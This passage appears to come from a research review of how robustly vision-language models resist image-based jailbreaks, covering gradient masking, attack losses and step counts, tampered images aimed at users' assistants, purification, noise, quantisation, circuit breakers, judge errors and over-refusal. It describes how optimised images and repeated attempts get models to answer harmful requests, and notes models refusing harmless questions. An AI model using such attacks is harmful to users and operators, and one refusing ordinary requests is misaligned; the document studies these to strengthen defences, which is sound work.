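Gradient masking often shows up in attack results. A good attack should succeed at least as often when the perturbation bound grows, so if its success falls, the search is probably failing. Another sign is that images made on another model work better than images optimised on the defended model itself. Neither sign is proof, because attacks can search badly for other reasons. For example, the jailbreak attack of Malik and colleagues produced fewer toxic outputs at a bound of 64/255 than at 16/255 on a model with no defence.

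The main published tests of the adversarially trained models did not use adaptive attacks. Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM with six existing attacks. They optimised the white-box ones against the trained weights, which avoids the most basic mistake, but they did not design any of the six around SafeMLLM's training procedure. Lu and colleagues' test of ProEAT was weaker still, because it assumed an attacker with access only to the public interface.

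Gradient masking is nevertheless unlikely to explain most of SafeMLLM's robustness. The method changes only the model's weights, so every operation between the pixels and the loss remains differentiable. Training can still distort the loss so that its gradients become a poor guide for an attacker, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. But that cannot explain why AutoDAN and FigStep failed almost completely against SafeMLLM, because AutoDAN searches with a genetic algorithm and FigStep doesn't search at all. A better search may still find an image attack that works.

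### How hard the attack searches

Yin and colleagues ran ImgJP for 100 optimisation steps and the corpus-based attack for 5,000. A hundred steps were enough to break most undefended models, but breaking a model trained to resist may take more. Extra steps cannot raise the lowest loss, because the attacker can keep the best image found so far, but a lower loss does not guarantee more success on new requests.

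The choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two losses on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with the same bound of 32/255 and 5,000 steps for each. The corpus-based loss makes 66 harmful sentences more likely. The mixed loss adds examples in which harmless text leads to a harmful word. On AdvBench, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 16.9% of answers with an ordinary image, 25.5% with an image optimized with the corpus-based loss and 58.6% with one optimized with the mixed loss.

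Kim and colleagues argue that the corpus-based loss mostly rewards continuing text that is already toxic, because each word of a harmful sentence follows the harmful words before it. Optimizing the image on this loss therefore does little to make it turn a refusal into an answer. By their measure, 75% of the sentences in the corpus are explicitly toxic, compared with 1.5% of AdvBench requests, most of which ask for something harmful in neutral language.

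SafeMLLM was thus tested against a short search with a direct loss (ImgJP) and a long search with an indirect loss (the corpus-based attack). Neither result rules out a higher success rate for a long search with a direct loss. Yin and colleagues' training times imply about two seconds per attack step on the 7B LLaVA model with four requests, so 5,000 steps would take roughly three hours on one GPU. Optimising on 25 requests, as ImgJP does, would take longer but still need far less computation than training a VLM.

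A stronger attack can greatly reduce the measured robustness of a vision encoder. With perturbations bounded at 8/255, LLaVA with the FARE encoder had a captioning score of 39.0 under a standard attack, but 13.0 under the strongest attack of Malik and colleagues. A stronger attack can also change how defences compare. Accuracy on questions about images was 25.9% with FARE and 25.8% with the encoder AdvXL-H under the standard attack, but 14.2% and 21.3% under the stronger one.

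Earlier research had found that modifying the text prompt, for instance by warning the model that the image may contain a perturbation, helped against a standard attack. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack, the gains for a model with an ordinary encoder were marginal. They also attacked their own adversarially tuned model with two methods from a different family and got results similar to the standard attack's, so its robustness does not seem specific to one optimiser.

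### Does the image have to look normal?

Much of the research on adversarial robustness assumes a small perturbation bound, and Qi and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for jailbreaks. With ε = 4/255, a colour value can take at most nine of its 256 levels. Robustness from training within that range may carry over to larger changes, as it partly did for the AdvXL encoders, but the training alone is no reason to expect this. FARE no longer protected against toxic outputs at 128/255.

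Researchers still disagree on the right threat model. In their 2026 paper on Q-MLLM, Zhao and colleagues define a typical jailbreak image as a harmless picture with an imperceptible change. Rando and colleagues let the attacker distort the picture freely, arguing that the image does not need to keep any recognisable content.

The best argument for small bounds is that the attacker is not always the user. Someone might alter a product photograph on a website, or a picture in an email, and wait for another person's assistant to process it. That person may look at the picture too, and obvious noise would reveal the attack, so the attacker has good reason to keep the change small. Robustness to changes of up to 8/255 therefore removes a useful option for the attacker.

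In such an attack, however, the user usually asks an honest question and the attacker wants a false or manipulated answer, so success on harmful requests is the wrong measure. A targeted attack, which tries to force a particular output, is a better test. Malik and colleagues ran one for 10,000 steps on 25 photographs, with three target captions for each. It succeeded almost every time against models with the ordinary CLIP encoder, even at 4/255, while models with the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder largely resisted it at both 4/255 and 8/255.

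Bounded robustness is therefore useful when a third party supplies the image, but it is weak evidence when the user does. A developer who releases weights has to consider both. SafeMLLM was trained and tested without a pixel bound, which fits the threat from users. However, its jailbreak results do not show whether the model would describe a tampered photograph correctly.

### Defences that need less training

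Several defences skip adversarial training's attack loop or run it only on text. They are useful hard cases because some of their results look as good as those of adversarial training, but their tests vary widely in strength.

Diffusion purification cleans an image before the VLM processes it. Qi and colleagues tested a version called DiffPure, which first mixes the image x₀ with random noise η:

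x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · η

A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy pictures into natural ones, then removes the noise. Ideally, the noise hides the adversarial pattern and the diffusion model restores the picture without it. The table gives the percentage of MiniGPT-4's continuations that were toxic at three noise levels, √(1 − α_t). The rate was 34.8% with an ordinary, unpurified picture.

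| Adversarial image | Not purified | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| Unconstrained | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

Medium noise brought all four rates close to the baseline. Surprisingly, the smallest perturbation was the hardest to remove, and most of its effect remained at the other two noise levels. This could be specific to one image. There is also no reported rate for an ordinary picture after purification, so part of the drop in the rates might come from the processing itself.

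Qi and colleagues optimised the images without purification in place, so this was not an adaptive test. They warn that an adaptive attack might defeat purification. Purification is also separate from the model's weights, so someone running an open-weight VLM can leave it out.

JPEG compression is an even simpler way to disturb an adversarial pattern. Kim and colleagues tested it on the corpus-based attack and their own, and concluded that it neutralises only the corpus-based one. On HarmBench requests to LLaVA-1.5, compression reduced the corpus-based attack's success rate from 48.0% to 40.8%, close to the 39.2% for an ordinary image. The success rate of their own attack fell from 75.5% to 49.5% under the heavier of two compression settings.

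Compression removed about four fifths of the first attack's effect over the ordinary image and more than two thirds of the second's. The new attack still worked after compression mainly because it was stronger to begin with. But on AdvBench requests to InstructBLIP, it fell from 83.6% to 65.6%, close to the 62.1% for an ordinary image. Neither attack was optimised with compression in mind, so these results don't show how an adaptive attack would do.

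Random noise at test time has been tested more rigorously. Malik and colleagues added noise to each image just before LLaVA processed it, and tested this against an attacker who expected the noise and optimised the image to work on average across many noisy copies. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, captioning and question-answering scores recovered from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models. The adversarial features were fragile, as their similarity to the clean image's features rose from 0.53 to 0.71 when the noise increased.

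According to Malik and colleagues, the improvement from noise does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. They recommend noise as a "practical black-box defense", meaning a defence against an attacker who has the weights and gradients but does not know exactly what happens to the image at test time. They measured captions and answers to questions, not refusals, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

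Vector quantisation raises the question of gradient masking most directly. In Q-MLLM, Zhao and colleagues replace each projected patch vector H_j with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook:

H̃_j = e_k, where k = argmin_i ‖H_j − e_i‖²

Q-MLLM also maps a vector for the whole image to a codebook entry, which it uses to reject pictures that resemble known harmful ones. The paper reports that the model withstood an average of 98.4% of jailbreak attempts in tests that included ImgJP and the corpus-based attack.

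Quantisation can provide real protection, because a perturbation that leaves every vector nearest to the same codebook entry has no effect on the language model. But the step from H_j to H̃_j also has a zero gradient almost everywhere, like the rounding in the example above, and Zhao and colleagues say the design is meant to block the gradient. The 98.4% is strong evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attacks had a working substitute for the blocked gradient.

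Chameleon also converts images into discrete tokens. Images that Rando and colleagues found with approximate gradients jailbroke the unmodified model on 47.5% of requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. Chameleon's developers did not add quantisation as a defence, and Q-MLLM might do better. But the result shows that discrete image tokens do not by themselves make a model safe from optimised images.

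The most encouraging case is circuit breakers, a method that fine-tunes a model to disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful answers. Rando and colleagues applied it to Chameleon using only text data, then optimised new images against the protected model. The table shows the percentage of 80 requests on which each attack succeeded. The two image attacks approximate the gradient differently.

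| Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| One image per request, method A | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| One image per request, method B | 70.0 | 3.8 |
| Universal image, method B | 72.5 | 10.0 |
| GCG (text), one string per request | 63.8 | 10.0 |

Protection learned from text clearly carried over to images, but someone who had tried only method A would have reported perfect robustness. Images optimised separately for each request succeeded on three requests, while the universal image succeeded on eight. The best possible separate images must do at least as well as the universal image, because an attacker could use the universal image for every request. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that the separate searches missed images that work.

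These attacks were adaptive only in that Rando and colleagues optimised them on the protected weights. They still had the standard goal of making the model begin its reply affirmatively, and did not target the mechanism of circuit breakers. However, the test favoured the attacker in one way, because the approximation replaced Chameleon's normal image conversion during the test as well as optimisation. An attacker who could only upload a picture would probably have done worse.

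### Judges that miscount

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if the judge miscounts harmful answers. Kim and colleagues had four automatic judges score the same answers. The table shows the percentage of InstructBLIP's answers to AdvBench requests that each judge counted as harmful.

| Image | Detoxify | Perspective API | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 62.1 |
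| Corpus-based | 7.8 | 4.8 | 48.3 | 77.9 |
| Mixed loss | 44.3 | 43.5 | 76.4 | 83.6 |

Depending on the judge, the undefended model was rated almost perfectly safe or unsafe most of the time, and the corpus-based attack raised the measured rate by 4 to 34 percentage points. The results differ partly because the judges measure different things. Detoxify and the Perspective API rate only the toxicity of the wording. The GPT-4o column counts only answers with the maximum harm score of 10, whereas Llama Guard 3 classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. The mixed loss scores highest on all four, so the ranking of attacks is more reliable here than any absolute rate.

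Judges can also mistake a useless answer for a successful attack. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) found that refusal-phrase searches and language-model judges both frequently overestimate success. They sorted answers into irrelevant, refusing, superficially cooperative and actually harmful, and counted only the last group as successes. To check the method, two of them labelled 2,100 answers by hand, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs in about 88% of cases.

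Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the attack success rate by varying amounts. For ImgJP on LLaVA-1.5-13B, it gave a rate of 48.8% on AdvBench, while the stricter method of Geng and colleagues gave 46.4%. For another image attack, on the 7B model, the two methods gave 33.4% and 23.2%.

A judge's error of a few percentage points hardly matters when an attack succeeds half the time, but it can be larger than the differences between good defences. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a perfectly robust model will appear to fail on 2% of requests. When the rates are this low, researchers can read every flagged answer. ImgJP's successes against SafeMLLM, for example, came to only nine answers.

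Defences can also create new judging errors. With circuit breakers, Chameleon often produced gibberish, which the judges sometimes counted as a successful jailbreak. Rando and colleagues therefore did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as successes. The correction is sensible, but the reported rates now depend partly on that cutoff.

### Small test sets

Many of the most impressive rates come from 40 to 100 requests. If an attack fails on all n requests, and the requests are a random and independent sample, the highest true success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

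1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 7.2% for 40 requests and 3.7% for 80, so the zero for circuit breakers does not exclude a success rate of a few percent. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1% would take 299 requests without a success.

A universal attack uses the same image for every request, so testing more requests does not make up for an unlucky starting image. The evaluation should run the attack from several starting images and report the success rate of the best resulting image as well as the average, because an attacker would keep the best. It should then test that image on new requests, because its success rate on the requests used to select it may be too high.

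An attacker can also repeat a request. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 50, it is 64%. Some requests are much easier than others, so the average success rate rises more slowly than this, but an evaluation that samples one answer per request still understates how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

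### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so every robustness figure should be reported with a figure for harmless requests, including ones that merely sound dangerous. A model with circuit breakers can also answer in gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor help. Under the method A attack, Chameleon with circuit breakers refused 66% of the harmful requests and gave no harmful answers, so about a third of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

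For VLMs, the harmless requests should come with several kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank picture alone could make some models refuse far more often. Adversarial training could cause a similar increase in refusals. In SafeMLLM's training, the optimised vectors always accompany harmful requests, while harmless questions always come with ordinary images. A model could therefore lower its loss partly by learning to refuse any unusual input, regardless of the request.

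A model that learned to refuse any question about a perturbed image would look robust in jailbreak tests. A third party could then tamper with a picture to make the model refuse harmless questions about it. Pairing harmless questions with adversarial images would reveal the problem, but Yin and colleagues do not report that test for SafeMLLM.
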